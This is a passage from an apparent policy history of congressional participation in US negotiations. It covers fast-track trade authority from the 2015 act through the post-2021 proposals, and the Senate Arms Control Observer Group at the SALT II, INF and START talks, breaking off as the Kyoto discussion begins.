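Congress did include a few firmer conditions. One barred the fast vote for any agreement with a country in the lowest category of the State Department's annual report on human trafficking, which left the executive branch to decide whether a country met the condition. Malaysia, a party to the Trans-Pacific talks, was in that category when the act passed in June 2015. A month later, the State Department moved it up. Several members of Congress accused the department of doing this for the sake of the trade agreement, which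 it denied.

### How Congress can withdraw the fast vote

Under the act, the two houses could cancel the fast procedure for an agreement if, within 60 days of each other, each passed a resolution stating that the president had failed to notify or consult them. The definition of a failure to consult also covered an agreement that made no progress toward the objectives. But neither house could consider such a resolution unless its tax and tariff committee had reported it, and in the House the Rules Committee had to agree as well. An ordinary member with a grievance therefore needed the help of committee chairmen. The Congressional Research Service's *Implementing Bills for Trade Agreements* (2016) describes the tax and tariff committees as "the chief agents of Congress" in protecting its powers over trade agreements.

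A single house could also withdraw the procedure for itself. The Senate could do so only if the Finance Committee failed to recommend the implementing bill. The committee then had to report a resolution stating that the president had not consulted properly. If the Senate adopted it, senators could amend and filibuster the bill as usual. Opponents would have found it easier to defeat the bill itself, which took 51 votes, than to bring up the resolution over a filibuster, which took 60.

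The House version was easier to use. If the Ways and Means Committee reported the bill without recommending it, any member could introduce a similar resolution on the next legislative day. The committee could hold the resolution for only about six legislative days, and a simple majority of the House could then adopt it.

Each house can also take the simpler step of changing the deadlines for trade bills, which requires no finding about the president. The Constitution lets each house make its own rules, and these deadlines are among them. Congress acknowledged in the act that either house could change them at any time, like any other rule, and in the House a majority can do so in an afternoon.

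### The voting record

These are four of the main votes under the procedure, with the counts as usually given.

| Agreement | House vote | Senate vote |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo Round, 1979 | 395–7 | 90–4 |
| North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), 1993 | 234–200 | 61–38 |
| Central American agreement, 2005 | 217–215 | 55–45 |
| US–Mexico–Canada Agreement, 2019–20 | 385–41 | 89–10 |

The Congressional Research Service found in December 2022 that Congress had ultimately approved every agreement that presidents submitted under these procedures. The Senate Finance Committee counted eleven under the 2002 version of the law alone. This record is weaker evidence for involving Congress early than it seems, because the procedures also reduce the number of votes an agreement needs. The Central American agreement got 55 votes in the Senate, too few to overcome a filibuster or approve a treaty, so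 it needed the limit on debate to pass, regardless of what the earlier consultations had achieved. NAFTA got 61 votes, enough to end a filibuster but not to approve a treaty. Only the Tokyo Round and the US–Mexico–Canada Agreement would have passed the Senate under any of the rules.

The House vote on the Central American agreement was closer still. The bill passed 217–215, so one switched vote would have defeated it. Republican leaders kept the vote open far longer than the usual fifteen minutes while they looked for support. Early consultation had not produced a broad majority, though it may have helped win the last few votes.

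Presidents can also avoid a defeat by not submitting an agreement, so the perfect record is a clear case of the selection effect. Much of the opposition to trade agreements comes out earlier, when Congress decides whether to offer the fast procedure. The House rejected a renewal in 1998 by 243 votes to 180, passed one in 2002 by 215 to 212, and passed the 2015 act by 218 to 208. A president who negotiates under the procedure has therefore already won one hard vote on trade. An agreement with Jordan, signed in 2000 when the procedure had lapsed, passed both houses the next year by voice vote. This shows only that an easy agreement can pass without the fast procedure, since Jordan was a small trading partner and a valued ally.

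### Colombia, 2008

The Bush administration signed a trade agreement with Colombia in November 2006, two weeks after Democrats won control of both houses of Congress. The new House leaders asked for stronger terms on labor, the environment and access to medicines in four pending agreements, including Colombia's. The administration accepted these terms in May 2007, and Colombia agreed to change the text it had already signed. Many Democrats still opposed the agreement, mainly because gunmen had killed large numbers of Colombian trade unionists and courts had convicted few of the killers.

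On April 8, 2008, President George W. Bush submitted the implementing bill without the consent of Speaker Nancy Pelosi. Earlier presidents had always agreed on the timing with congressional leaders first. Once Bush submitted the bill, the House had 60 days in session to vote on it. Two days later, the House voted 224–195 to suspend the deadlines for this bill, using its power over its own rules rather than the formal resolution on failure to consult. The bill expired when that Congress ended.

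Bush's supporters thought the Speaker had broken the promise the system depended on. They had a point, since Congress had offered a vote by a fixed date in return for consultation. Her defenders could answer that Bush had also broken an understanding, and that a forced vote might well have led Congress to reject the agreement. Foreign governments learned that the guarantee of a vote depended on the president's relations with the Speaker.

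In 2011, the Obama administration and Colombia settled on a plan to protect union members and prosecute their attackers. Congress approved a new implementing bill for the trade agreement with Colombia that October, nearly five years after the signing, by 262 votes to 167 in the House and 66 to 33 in the Senate. The agreement still qualified for the fast procedure because the governments had signed it before the 2002 law expired in July 2007. The earlier consultations under that law had not settled the dispute, and members of Congress obtained almost all of their changes to the text and further promises on labor rights after the signing.

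### The Trans-Pacific Partnership, 2010 to 2017

U.S. negotiators worked without a trade promotion law for most of the Trans-Pacific Partnership talks, which began in 2010, three years after the previous law expired. The Obama administration notified and consulted Congress roughly as the old law would have required, and by its own count held well over a thousand meetings with members and staff. But Congress did not adopt its new objectives until June 2015. By then only a few hard disputes remained, so a new list of American aims could not change much. The twelve governments finished negotiating that October.

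Obama notified Congress of his plan to sign the Trans-Pacific Partnership on November 5, 2015, the day the governments released the text. They signed it in New Zealand on February 4, 2016, one day after the 90-day waiting period ended. The next step was an implementing bill, but Obama did not have the votes to pass it.

One of the most damaging complaints came from Orrin Hatch, the Republican chairman of the Finance Committee, who had helped write the 2015 act. One of the act's objectives was for intellectual property rules to "reflect a standard of protection similar to that found in United States law". US law gives makers of biologics, which are drugs made from living cells, twelve years before competitors can rely on their test data. The agreement required only eight years, or five years together with other measures. Other governments had refused to accept a longer period because they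 feared expensive medicines, and many House Democrats shared that fear. If Obama had tried to satisfy Hatch, he would probably have lost some of his few Democratic supporters.

The administration could argue, probably correctly, that the agreement made progress toward the objective, but this did not help. The objectives mattered less as a legal test than as a public statement of what Hatch and his allies would expect, and they had been reasonably clear on biologics. If Congress had adopted the objectives in 2010, American negotiators might have held out for more on biologics and offered more on other issues, or they might have learned sooner that no version of the agreement could satisfy both Hatch and the other eleven governments.

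Any trade agreement would have faced difficult politics in 2016. Both major presidential candidates opposed the Trans-Pacific Partnership, and the Senate majority leader, Mitch McConnell, ruled out a vote before the election. After Donald Trump won, the Obama administration stopped seeking a vote, and Trump withdrew the US signature in January 2017. The other eleven countries signed their own version in March 2018. They suspended about twenty provisions, many of which the United States had asked for, including the one on biologics.

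### The US–Mexico–Canada Agreement, 2017 to 2020

The Trump administration used the 2015 act to replace NAFTA. It notified Congress in May 2017 and began talks in August. On August 31, 2018, it gave notice that it would sign, which allowed the three governments to sign on November 30, the day before a new president took office in Mexico. But three weeks before the signing, Democrats won control of the House, which put Pelosi in line to become Speaker again. The House had set aside the statutory deadline for a trade vote in 2008, when she was Speaker, so Trump could not count on the deadlines to force her to hold a vote.

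Pelosi appointed a group of House Democrats, led by Richard Neal of the Ways and Means Committee, to negotiate with the Trade Representative, Robert Lighthizer. They spent months working out changes with him, which he then had to negotiate with Mexico and Canada. The governments signed a revised text in December 2019. It no longer required ten years of protection for biologics and stopped a country from blocking dispute panels. It also created a rapid process for complaints about workers' rights at individual factories. The main American labor federation, which had fought NAFTA, endorsed the agreement.

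The House passed the implementing bill nine days later. House Democrats had opposed NAFTA by 156 votes to 102 in 1993, but they supported its replacement by 193 to 38. This is the clearest case in the trade record of members changing an agreement and then voting for it. Trump had presented much the same agreement a year earlier, but it had not advanced in Congress. Some of the support had other causes, since Trump had threatened to withdraw from NAFTA and few members wanted to risk trade with Canada and Mexico. But that threat had existed throughout, and Pelosi scheduled a vote only after the changes.

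The case supports bargaining directly with the people who control the vote more than it supports the procedure in the 2015 act. The Democrats did their most important work after the first signature, so it was not early involvement in the usual sense. That work also involved only one party in one house, and several Republican senators resented learning the terms so late. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress did not receive the revised text before the bill was introduced and held no mock markup on it. Members who had not taken part in the bargaining therefore had less time to study the final text than the act's drafters had intended.

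It also weakens the claim that fast track protects other countries from second demands. The ban on amendments stops individual members from rewriting an agreement on the floor, but the majority party can still refuse a vote until the president reopens the talks. President Clinton had added side agreements on labor and the environment to NAFTA in 1993, after his predecessor signed it, and Colombia had to accept changes in 2007. Mexico and Canada may have expected similar demands, and a careful government would have held back a concession to meet them.

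### Since the procedure lapsed in 2021

The 2015 act's negotiating authority expired on July 1, 2021, and President Biden did not ask Congress to renew it. His administration pursued more limited arrangements that did not cut tariffs, such as agreements with Asian and Pacific countries on supply chains and other economic matters. It planned to conclude these as executive agreements, but the Finance Committee insisted that Congress had to approve them.

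In 2023, Congress tried to set terms for trade negotiations without offering a fast vote in return. The administration had signed a modest trade agreement with Taiwan on its own authority. Congress passed a law that approved the agreement and required the administration to show the relevant committees draft texts of any further agreement before sending them to Taiwan. Biden signed the law but said he would treat such requirements as non-binding where they infringed his power to negotiate. His objection is consistent with the Justice Department's view of conditions that Congress imposes without offering a faster vote.

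President Trump relied even less on Congress after he returned to office in 2025. He raised tariffs on most countries by his own order, then offered lower rates to governments that accepted his terms. Because he had imposed the tariffs himself, he could lower them without an implementing bill. Some of the resulting deals were non-binding outlines, but others, including agreements with Malaysia and Cambodia in October 2025, were full texts with detailed commitments. The administration made these deals without the notice periods, advisory groups and published objectives of the 2015 act.

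This was fast, but it gave the other governments little assurance, because a president can reverse a tariff cut that rests on his own order. In 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against many of the tariffs that Trump had used as leverage, so some governments had made concessions to escape duties that he had no power to impose. LeClercq (2026), in *Democrats won Congress. Now they must win back trade policy*, blames the lapse of the old procedure for "rushed deals with unrealistic commitments" and cites the Cambodian agreement, which the two governments negotiated in months. She was a labor official at the Trade Representative's office during Trump's first term and is arguing for a larger role for Congress. She also criticizes Biden, who in her view acted alone too and got little for it. The older procedure had also produced deals with unrealistic commitments, but its slower pace gave members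 of Congress time to notice them.

No general renewal of trade promotion authority appears to be pending as of December 2026, though members of Congress have introduced narrower bills. Senators Chris Coons, a Democrat, and Jerry Moran, a Republican, introduced one in February 2025 to authorize a trade agreement with the United Kingdom (U.S. Senate, 2025). The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg lists another, on digital trade, from Coons and the Republican Todd Young in December 2025.

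Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Finance Committee, proposed a more ambitious bill in July 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Congressional Trade Powers Reform Act of 2026* (2026) would prevent any binding trade agreement from taking effect until Congress approved it by law. Its definition covers agreements that would require the United States either to change its law or to keep it as it is. The second category would include agreements such as the one on digital trade with Japan that took effect in 2020, which the first Trump administration concluded without Congress because it required no new statute.

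The bill would also create a joint committee of ten members, five from each house, to review the president's tariff proposals and oversee trade talks. The committee would appoint its own trade representative, who would report directly to Congress. The administration would have to accredit the representative as a member of US delegations. The Incompatibility Clause would not be an obstacle, because the representative would be an employee of Congress and not a member. A president might still object to a delegate he could not choose or dismiss.

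Wyden's plan guarantees quick votes on tariffs but, unlike fast track, does not guarantee a prompt vote on trade agreements or ban amendments to them. It would still require that agreements be approved, so foreign governments would again be unsure, as they were after the Kennedy Round, whether Congress might change a text they had signed. The Senate Finance Committee's *Wyden Introduces Bill to Reassert Congressional Authority Over International Trade* (2026) presented the bill as a way to end abrupt changes in trade policy from one president to the next. Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, which improves the prospects for a bill of this kind, but Trump could veto it. All three bills will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

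## Senators and staff at the nuclear arms talks, 1977 to 1992

Arms treaties need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and Congress has never offered presidents a fast vote on them like the one on trade agreements. During the second round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks with the Soviet Union, known as SALT II, Jimmy Carter's administration tried to prepare for the Senate vote by naming members of both houses as advisers to the American delegation. Early in 1977, Henry Jackson of Washington, the Senate's leading Democratic skeptic on arms control, sent Carter a long memorandum. That March, the administration proposed much deeper cuts than its predecessor had sought, which was roughly what Jackson wanted. According to the Office of the Historian, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, balked at discarding the terms already under discussion. The final treaty stayed closer to those terms, and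 Jackson opposed it.

The SALT II negotiators finished in May 1979. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance, whose remarks appear in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, spoke that day of "the national debate which we now commence", as if the debate at home began only when the talks ended. At a White House briefing shortly before he met Brezhnev, summarized in the CIA's *White House Briefing on SALT II*, Carter said that some senators were out of date and did not know the details of the agreement, while others did not trust the Russians. His remarks suggest that the congressional advisers had not passed on what they learned to some of their colleagues. He also warned that amending the treaty would amount to rejecting it, because the two governments would have to renegotiate everything.

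Carter and Brezhnev signed the SALT II treaty in June. It limited each side to 2,400 long-range missile launchers and bombers, with the limit later falling to 2,250. Nineteen senators signed a letter setting out serious concerns. According to Brumage's *Senator Byrd and the SALT II Treaty*, the Democratic majority leader, Robert Byrd of West Virginia, led a delegation to the Soviet Union that summer to speak with Brezhnev.

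The Committee on Foreign Relations meanwhile tried to settle which of the Senate's conditions the Soviet Union would have to accept. Eugene Rostow, a former law school dean who opposed the treaty, had told the committee that a reservation "has the same effect as a letter from my mother". The committee therefore sorted its conditions into three groups, as the Congressional Research Service explains: those that concerned only the United States, those that had to go to Moscow in a formal note, and those that needed explicit Soviet agreement. Vance promised that the president would treat all of them as binding. The committee recommended the treaty 9 to 6 in November, but Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December. Carter then asked the Senate to put off its debate, and it never voted on the treaty.

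Two earlier treaties had also stalled. Richard Nixon signed one in 1974 that limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, and Gerald Ford signed another in 1976 that applied the same limit to nuclear explosions for civilian purposes, such as excavation. The Senate did not approve either until 1990, after the two governments had strengthened the rules for checking compliance. By the start of 1985, Byrd, now the minority leader, and Bob Dole of Kansas, the new Republican majority leader, had decided that the Senate learned about arms treaties too late. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Evolution of the Senate Arms Control Observer Group* reports Byrd's complaint that the Committee on Foreign Relations became expert on each treaty, while the rest of the Senate began to understand it only after the talks were over.

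SALT II fits that explanation only in part. Congress had advisers at those talks, and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan stopped the treaty just before the floor debate. But the treaty probably lacked the votes to pass even before then, and Carter's remarks support Byrd's view that many senators knew too little about it.

### The Observer Group of 1985

On January 3, 1985, the first day of the new Congress, the Senate unanimously passed a resolution from Dole and Byrd that created the Senate Arms Control Observer Group. It had ten members, five from each party, although Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats. Dole and Byrd also belonged to it as party leaders. The co-chairmen were the Republicans Ted Stevens of Alaska and Richard Lugar of Indiana and the Democrats Sam Nunn of Georgia and Claiborne Pell of Rhode Island. Lugar and Pell led their parties on the Foreign Relations Committee, and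 Nunn was the senior Democrat on Armed Services, so the group included senators who were likely to run the hearings on any treaty.

The other Republicans were Malcolm Wallop of Wyoming, John Warner of Virginia and Don Nickles of Oklahoma, and the other Democrats were Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts, Daniel Patrick Moynihan of New York and Al Gore of Tennessee. They disagreed widely about nuclear weapons. Kennedy had campaigned for a freeze on building them, while Wallop was an early advocate of missile defenses in space.

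Pell had the longest record of influencing arms agreements before signature. In 1967 he introduced resolutions calling for a ban on nuclear weapons on the seabed, and the Senate approved a treaty on the subject in 1972 by 83 votes to none. In 1973 the Senate passed another of his resolutions, which suggested wording for a ban on changing the weather or the environment as a weapon of war. A convention with that aim took effect for the United States in January 1980. Congress helped start both negotiations, although neither agreement required the United States to give up weapons it much wanted.

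According to the Federation of American Scientists, the founding resolution directed the observers to consult with and advise the American negotiators and to "monitor and report to the Senate" on the talks. The group's first press release, the Office of Senator Bob Dole's *Senate Arms Control Observers Hail Start of New Talks* (1985), described the advisory duty more modestly. The senators would give advice when the administration asked for it, and they would "not function as negotiators". As official observers on the US delegation, they did not negotiate on the president's instructions or sign the result, which avoided most of the trouble over McKinley's commissioners in 1898.

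A resolution of one house cannot oblige the president to admit anyone to his delegation, so the group also needed Ronald Reagan's consent. His secretary of state, George Shultz, welcomed the group in a letter two days after the vote, hoping it would help produce negotiating positions with wide support in both parties. The senators also promised that if the talks failed, they would help explain the reasons to the public. This was useful to the administration because its critics doubted that it wanted an agreement at all.

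### What the observers did in Geneva

The new talks opened in Geneva on March 12, 1985, with separate negotiating groups for long-range missiles and bombers, shorter-range missiles, and weapons in space. The Reagan Library (1985) lists John Tower of Texas as head of one American group. Tower had chaired the Senate Committee on Armed Services until he retired that January. By choosing a retired senator, Reagan got a negotiator whom other senators knew well and avoided the questions about the Incompatibility Clause and about a senator voting on his own work.

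Ten of the twelve senators attended the opening. The Los Angeles Times' *Preliminaries Past, Arms Talks Begin in Earnest Today* reported that eight House members also came, and that Gore and Stevens stayed on after the others flew home. Gore said they had both taken part in the US delegation's working sessions. He expected at least one senator to be in Geneva "with rare exceptions" whenever the talks were in session, even if they lasted for years. This was ambitious because senators also had to vote in Washington.

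In meetings with the negotiators, senators could ask questions, give their own views and hear confidential information. Between trips, the group held closed briefings at the Capitol. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Thoughts on Strengthening Senate Oversight of Nuclear Arms Control* (2013) says the organizers took care to make senators feel part of the process, so that support could build slowly instead of having to be won just before a vote. The article argues for reviving the group, but its account of the method is plausible, because a senator who has raised a worry with the chief negotiator and later sees it addressed in the text has a reason to defend the treaty.

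In a joint statement in March 1985, the observers praised Reagan's commitment to arms control and asked him to be creative and flexible. They also told the Soviet Union that it would have to answer American complaints about breaches of existing agreements if it wanted a treaty "that can be ratified". The Soviet government might have taken the same message from an American diplomat for a bargaining tactic, but the senators would be voting on the treaty themselves.

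Steve Symms of Idaho, a Republican outside the group, went further that October. In *Letter from Steve Symms to the President*, Symms (1985) predicted that no new treaty could win two-thirds of the Senate until the Soviet Union reversed its pattern of violations. But the Senate approved a new treaty less than three years later, while the two governments were still arguing over a Soviet radar station in Siberia. The observers were wiser to demand better answers without making a prediction they might have to stand by.

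Senators could also meet members of the Soviet delegation, though only informally. The Logan Act of 1799 makes it a crime for an American citizen without authority to deal with a foreign government over a dispute with the United States. But in 1975, after two senators held talks with Cuban officials, the State Department concluded that the act did not stop members of Congress from talking to foreign officials as part of their legislative work. One of the two, George McGovern, had told the Cubans that he could not negotiate and had come to listen. The observers in Geneva had an even stronger legal position because the administration had agreed to their presence.

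The group had no formal power over a treaty. It could not hold up the talks, require the administration to take its advice, or promise the votes of other senators. Once the president submitted a treaty, the Committee on Foreign Relations considered it as before. The group also depended on the Senate to keep it going. The Congressional Record's *Arms Control*, an index to the debates of 1987, lists a resolution to reauthorize it and new appointments that included Dan Quayle of Indiana and Arlen Specter of Pennsylvania.

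### What staff did

Less is on record about the senators' aides, though they probably did most of the detailed work. The Federation of American Scientists reports that aides attended the closed briefings and that some could also read classified material on the negotiations. At least one aide seems to have gone on the first trip, because the Office of Senator Bob Dole listed a contact in Geneva, Bob Bell, along with two press contacts in Washington.

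Aides were useful because a negotiation that lasts several years produces many instructions, cables, drafts and meeting notes, and few senators have time to read more than summaries. An aide who had followed the talks could find the pages relevant to a senator's question and draft a better question to send back. When the Senate later won access to the negotiating records of two treaties, it created an Arms Control Treaty Review Support Office to store such documents and help people use them. The State Department agreed to the terms of access in February 1988.

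Members of Congress and their aides also served as advisers and observers at the 1992 United Nations environment conference and its preparatory meetings, according to the Congressional Research Service. Aides are easier to place on a delegation than senators because they can stay for weeks and raise no problem under the Incompatibility Clause. But the senator still has to trust the aide's judgment, and other senators have less reason to trust it.

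### The quarrel over the ABM Treaty

Soon after the talks began, the Reagan administration reinterpreted the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which gave senators a new reason to want to know what negotiators had said to one another. The treaty, which the Senate approved in 1972, barred the United States and the Soviet Union from developing, testing or deploying missile defenses at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Reagan wanted to develop defenses in space under his Strategic Defense Initiative, and in 1985 his administration announced that the treaty allowed both countries to develop and test such systems if they used newer physical principles, as lasers did.

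Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, argued that the treaty's text was ambiguous and that the classified record of the negotiations supported the broader reading. The senators who had approved the treaty had not seen that record. They had relied on what officials told them in hearings, as senators usually do. If Sofaer was right, senators could study a treaty carefully and question every witness without learning what they were voting for.

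Nunn and Carl Levin, a Michigan Democrat, demanded and got the ABM Treaty's negotiating record. In a series of long speeches in March and May 1987, Nunn concluded that this record, the Senate's 1972 proceedings and the later conduct of both governments contradicted Sofaer. Nunn usually favored strong defenses, so the administration could not easily dismiss him as an opponent of the military. Joseph Biden of Delaware proposed a resolution to limit the president's freedom to reinterpret the treaty, and the Committee on Foreign Relations reported it to the Senate.

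The dispute was still going on when Reagan and the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on December 8, 1987. The treaty banned all U.S. and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of about 300 to 3,400 miles. The Soviet Union would destroy some 1,750 missiles and the United States about half as many. Before voting, the Senate asked for the negotiating record of this treaty as well.

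The Senate got the INF negotiating record, but its value was doubtful. In recollections published in the Foreign Service Journal (2012), a member of the INF delegation called the record massive and doubted that any senator had ever reviewed it. The Committee on Foreign Relations thought that the Senate should not make a habit of such requests, because negotiators might write less candidly if they expected senators to read every cable, and the Senate would be taking on a large task "with no clear purpose".

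Biden wanted the negotiating record to matter less, so he wrote a condition for the resolution of ratification, which Byrd and the Republican William Cohen of Maine helped to revise on the floor. It requires the United States to interpret the INF Treaty according to the "common understanding" that the president and the Senate shared at the time of the vote. That understanding rests first on the text of the treaty and the resolution, then on what the president and his officials told the Senate the text meant when they sought its consent. A later president can adopt a different interpretation only if the Senate consents to a new treaty or protocol or Congress passes a law. The Senate adopted the condition on May 26, 1988, by 72 to 27. Reagan protested but ratified the treaty, and the next two administrations accepted the condition's principles.

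The condition covers official statements made to the Senate and its committees in seeking consent, which would not normally include what a negotiator told two senators over lunch in Geneva. An observer who heard an important assurance during the talks therefore had to get an official to repeat it at a hearing for the condition to cover it.

### The INF Treaty in the Senate

Senators had followed the INF negotiations in other ways before the Observer Group existed. In 1982, the Committee on Foreign Relations used Paul Nitze's nomination as an ambassador to question him about the talks he was leading, in one open session and one closed one. Nitze needed the Senate's approval because he had already led the talks for six months, and a 1972 law did not allow the president to let anyone hold an ambassador's rank for longer than that without a Senate vote.

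By the time Reagan submitted the treaty, Nunn and Pell chaired two of the three committees that examined it, because Democrats had won the Senate in 1986. But Jesse Helms of North Carolina, the treaty's main opponent, had used his seniority to replace Lugar as the senior Republican on the Committee on Foreign Relations. The group, which Dole and Byrd had set up with senior committee members from both parties, therefore no longer included the senior Republican on the most important committee. The committee nevertheless approved the treaty by 17 votes to 2 at the end of March, after 21 days of hearings and debate. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Panel Approves INF Treaty, 17-2* reported that Republicans were furious about the condition on interpretation, although most of them supported the treaty.

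Nunn caused the administration more trouble than Helms did. The delegation member recalled in The Foreign Service Journal that Nunn objected to the treaty's wording, including a double negative that might have let the Soviet Union keep producing a key part of the SS-20, its main intermediate-range missile. The Americans thought they had answered him thoroughly, but their negotiators eventually had to return to Geneva and settle the point with "puzzled but intensely irritated" Soviet counterparts. The administration also had to answer hundreds of written questions from the Senate.

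Nunn had co-chaired the Observer Group since its first day, yet he raised this problem only after the president had signed the treaty. The group was meant to find such problems while they were still easy to fix, but the drafters wrote much of the final wording in a rush at the end of 1987, when no outsider could easily have checked it. His late objection therefore does not necessarily show that three years of observing had failed. Nunn's knowledge of the subject may also have helped him to spot a real gap. The delegation member offered a less flattering explanation, that Democrats wanted to approve the treaty without giving Republicans all the credit in an election year, so they had to find flaws they could claim to have fixed.

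The same recollection gives a broader reason to doubt the value of observers. American negotiators had kept in touch with a core group of senators throughout, because they knew how many treaties had failed in the Senate. But the process "didn't lend itself to casual congressional engagement", and until the last stage the talks often seemed to be making no progress. A senator who flew in for three days in 1985 or 1986 would have heard both sides repeat familiar positions. When the talks began to progress, Reagan, Gorbachev and their foreign ministers made many of the important decisions at their own meetings, away from the delegations the observers had come to watch.

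This is one diplomat's view, and diplomats seldom like having legislators around. The visits may still have been useful, since part of their purpose was to learn the subject during the slow years. But the diplomat's view suggests that Gore was right to want someone in Geneva nearly all the time, and that a good aide who stayed for months might have been more useful than several senators on short visits.

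The Senate approved the INF Treaty on May 27, 1988, by 93 votes to 5, two days before Reagan was due to meet Gorbachev in Moscow. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Ratifies INF; Dole and Byrd to Fly to Moscow*, as many as 90 senators had already expressed support, so the result was in little doubt. Republicans had a treaty from their own president, most Democrats had wanted one for years, and hardly anyone wanted Reagan to arrive in Moscow without the Senate's approval. The opponents were Helms, Symms, Wallop, the Republican Gordon Humphrey and the Democrat Ernest Hollings. Wallop was a founding member of the Observer Group, although the Federation of American Scientists states that all the original members voted in favor. Reagan invited Dole and Byrd to bring the ratification documents to Moscow.

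Earlier that day the Senate had voted 94 to 4 for a proposal by Helms that the president consult it on further arms talks. Helms had first offered a stronger version. Supporters of arms control liked early consultation because it might build a majority for the next treaty, while Helms could like it because it would give him more time to fight one. The vote therefore shows only that senators wanted to be involved, whatever their purpose.

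### Can Congress insist on a place at the talks?

The observers were in Geneva because Reagan had agreed to have them. Two years after the INF vote, Congress tested whether it could require a president to include its representatives, in this case those from the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe, or Helsinki Commission. Congress had created the commission in 1976 to monitor promises on human rights and security that the United States, the Soviet Union and 33 other countries had made in Helsinki. Eighteen of its 21 members came from Congress, and its staff were congressional employees. They had served on American delegations to the follow-up conferences since the late 1970s.

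Congress wanted to make that custom compulsory. A bill funding the State Department for 1990 and 1991 barred the department from spending its international conference money on any delegation to the European security conference, or to meetings within its framework, unless the delegation included representatives of the commission. This was relevant to arms control because governments were then negotiating limits on tanks, artillery and other conventional forces in Europe within the same framework.

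The White House asked the Justice Department for its opinion. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Issues Raised by Foreign Relations Authorization Bill* (February 16, 1990) found the requirement plainly unconstitutional on two grounds. The first was that only the president negotiates for the United States, so he must be free to choose who speaks for him. The opinion relied above all on *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.*, a 1936 Supreme Court decision in which the Court wrote that the president "alone negotiates" and that the Senate cannot intrude.

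The lawyers' second objection concerned secrecy. A representative of Congress on the delegation would hear everything and presumably report back, so the president could no longer decide what to disclose and when. The lawyers quoted John Jay's argument in *The Federalist* that some informants would trust the president, but not the Senate, with a secret. They also cited George Washington's decision in 1794 to withhold parts of the diplomatic correspondence with France that senators had requested. In their view, Congress could not use its control of funding to get around these objections, because it may not make a president give up a constitutional power in return for money he needs to do his job.

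George H. W. Bush signed the bill the same day and announced that he would treat the requirement as a recommendation. The Justice Department had advised him that he could accept the money and ignore the condition, because the rest of the law would work without it.

These were the president's own lawyers, and no court has ruled on the question. Their best quotation, from the 1936 decision in *Curtiss-Wright*, is weaker than it looks because that case concerned a ban on arms sales that Congress had authorized, so the Court did not have to decide whether Congress could add someone to a delegation. In 2015, in a case about passports, the Court declined to read *Curtiss-Wright* as giving the president unlimited power over foreign relations. But it has never suggested that Congress may choose the president's negotiators. The lawyers' argument about choosing negotiators seems stronger than their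 argument about secrecy, since presidents had already let senators and cleared aides learn a good deal about confidential talks.

The opinion does not rule out a body like the Observer Group, whose members attended with the president's agreement and did not speak for the United States. But it would be a serious obstacle to the congressional trade representative that Senator Wyden's 2026 bill would place on US delegations.

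In 1990 Bush denied that he was legally required to include the Helsinki Commission's representatives in delegations, but the Congressional Research Service found that later delegations regularly included them. The representatives knew the subject, and leaving them out would have annoyed members of Congress whose votes he needed on other matters.

### START, 1985 to 1992

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) took longer to negotiate than the INF Treaty and was the fullest test of the Observer Group. It limited each side to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers and, under its counting rules, 6,000 warheads. Bush and Gorbachev signed it in July 1991, more than six years after the observers watched the talks open. The United States had changed presidents and chief negotiators in that time, but all twelve original observers were still in the Senate when it voted on the treaty in the fall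 of 1992. Few of the officials who testified for the treaty had followed the subject for as long as these senators had.

The INF debate had also given senators a chance to influence START while it was still under negotiation, by questioning officials in Washington rather than flying to Geneva. A Republican senator told Time in 1988 that the INF hearings were "really a dress rehearsal for START". Conservatives used them to build a written record in favor of stricter inspections, which they could cite if the next treaty disappointed them. Administration witnesses, also preparing for START, stressed that the INF Treaty allowed up to twenty surprise inspections a year for its first three years and required the Soviet Union to destroy about twice as many missiles as the United States. Frank Carlucci, the secretary of defense, suggested applying unequal cuts to long-range missiles as well.

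The Soviet Union broke up five months after START was signed. Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan all had long-range nuclear weapons on their territory, and in May 1992 they agreed with the United States to take over the Soviet obligations. The Senate approved START on October 1, 1992. The Federation of American Scientists gives the vote as 93 to 6, almost the same as for the INF Treaty. By then the country that most worried the treaty's critics no longer existed, and voting against START would have meant opposing large cuts in weapons that several new governments were struggling to control. Any treaty with reasonable terms would probably have passed easily, with or without observers. The group may have mattered more in the late 1980s, when it gave senators of both parties a regular reason to study the treaty while it was still being negotiated.

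When the Senate approved START, it repeated the INF condition on interpretation and declared that the condition's principles applied to all treaties. It also instructed the president to seek, in any further agreement on long-range weapons, a way for the parties to monitor one another's stockpiles of nuclear warheads, which START did not provide. Three months later, Bush signed START II with Russia. It contained no such arrangement, but the Senate still approved it in 1996.

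## Kyoto, the test ban and the decline of the Observer Group, 1997 to 2008

By the time the Senate approved START II in January 1996, many of the conditions that had helped the Observer Group were gone. Republicans had won both houses of Congress in 1994, and Jesse Helms, the main opponent of the INF Treaty, now chaired the Committee on Foreign Relations, where he could delay a treaty for years. The Soviet Union had collapsed, so senators no longer had that pressing reason to study arms talks. Woolf wrote in *Arms Control in the 106th Congress* that fairly few members followed formal arms agreements, and that a growing share of those who did thought the agreements harmed US security.

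### The Byrd–Hagel resolution

In 1992 the Senate approved a United Nations convention on climate change, under which industrialized countries would voluntarily aim to hold greenhouse gas emissions at the 1990 level. The parties agreed in Berlin in 1995 to negotiate stronger commitments for those countries, but no new ones for developing countries such as China and India. A year later the Clinton administration proposed making the new limits legally binding. Governments planned to finish the agreement in Kyoto in December 1997.

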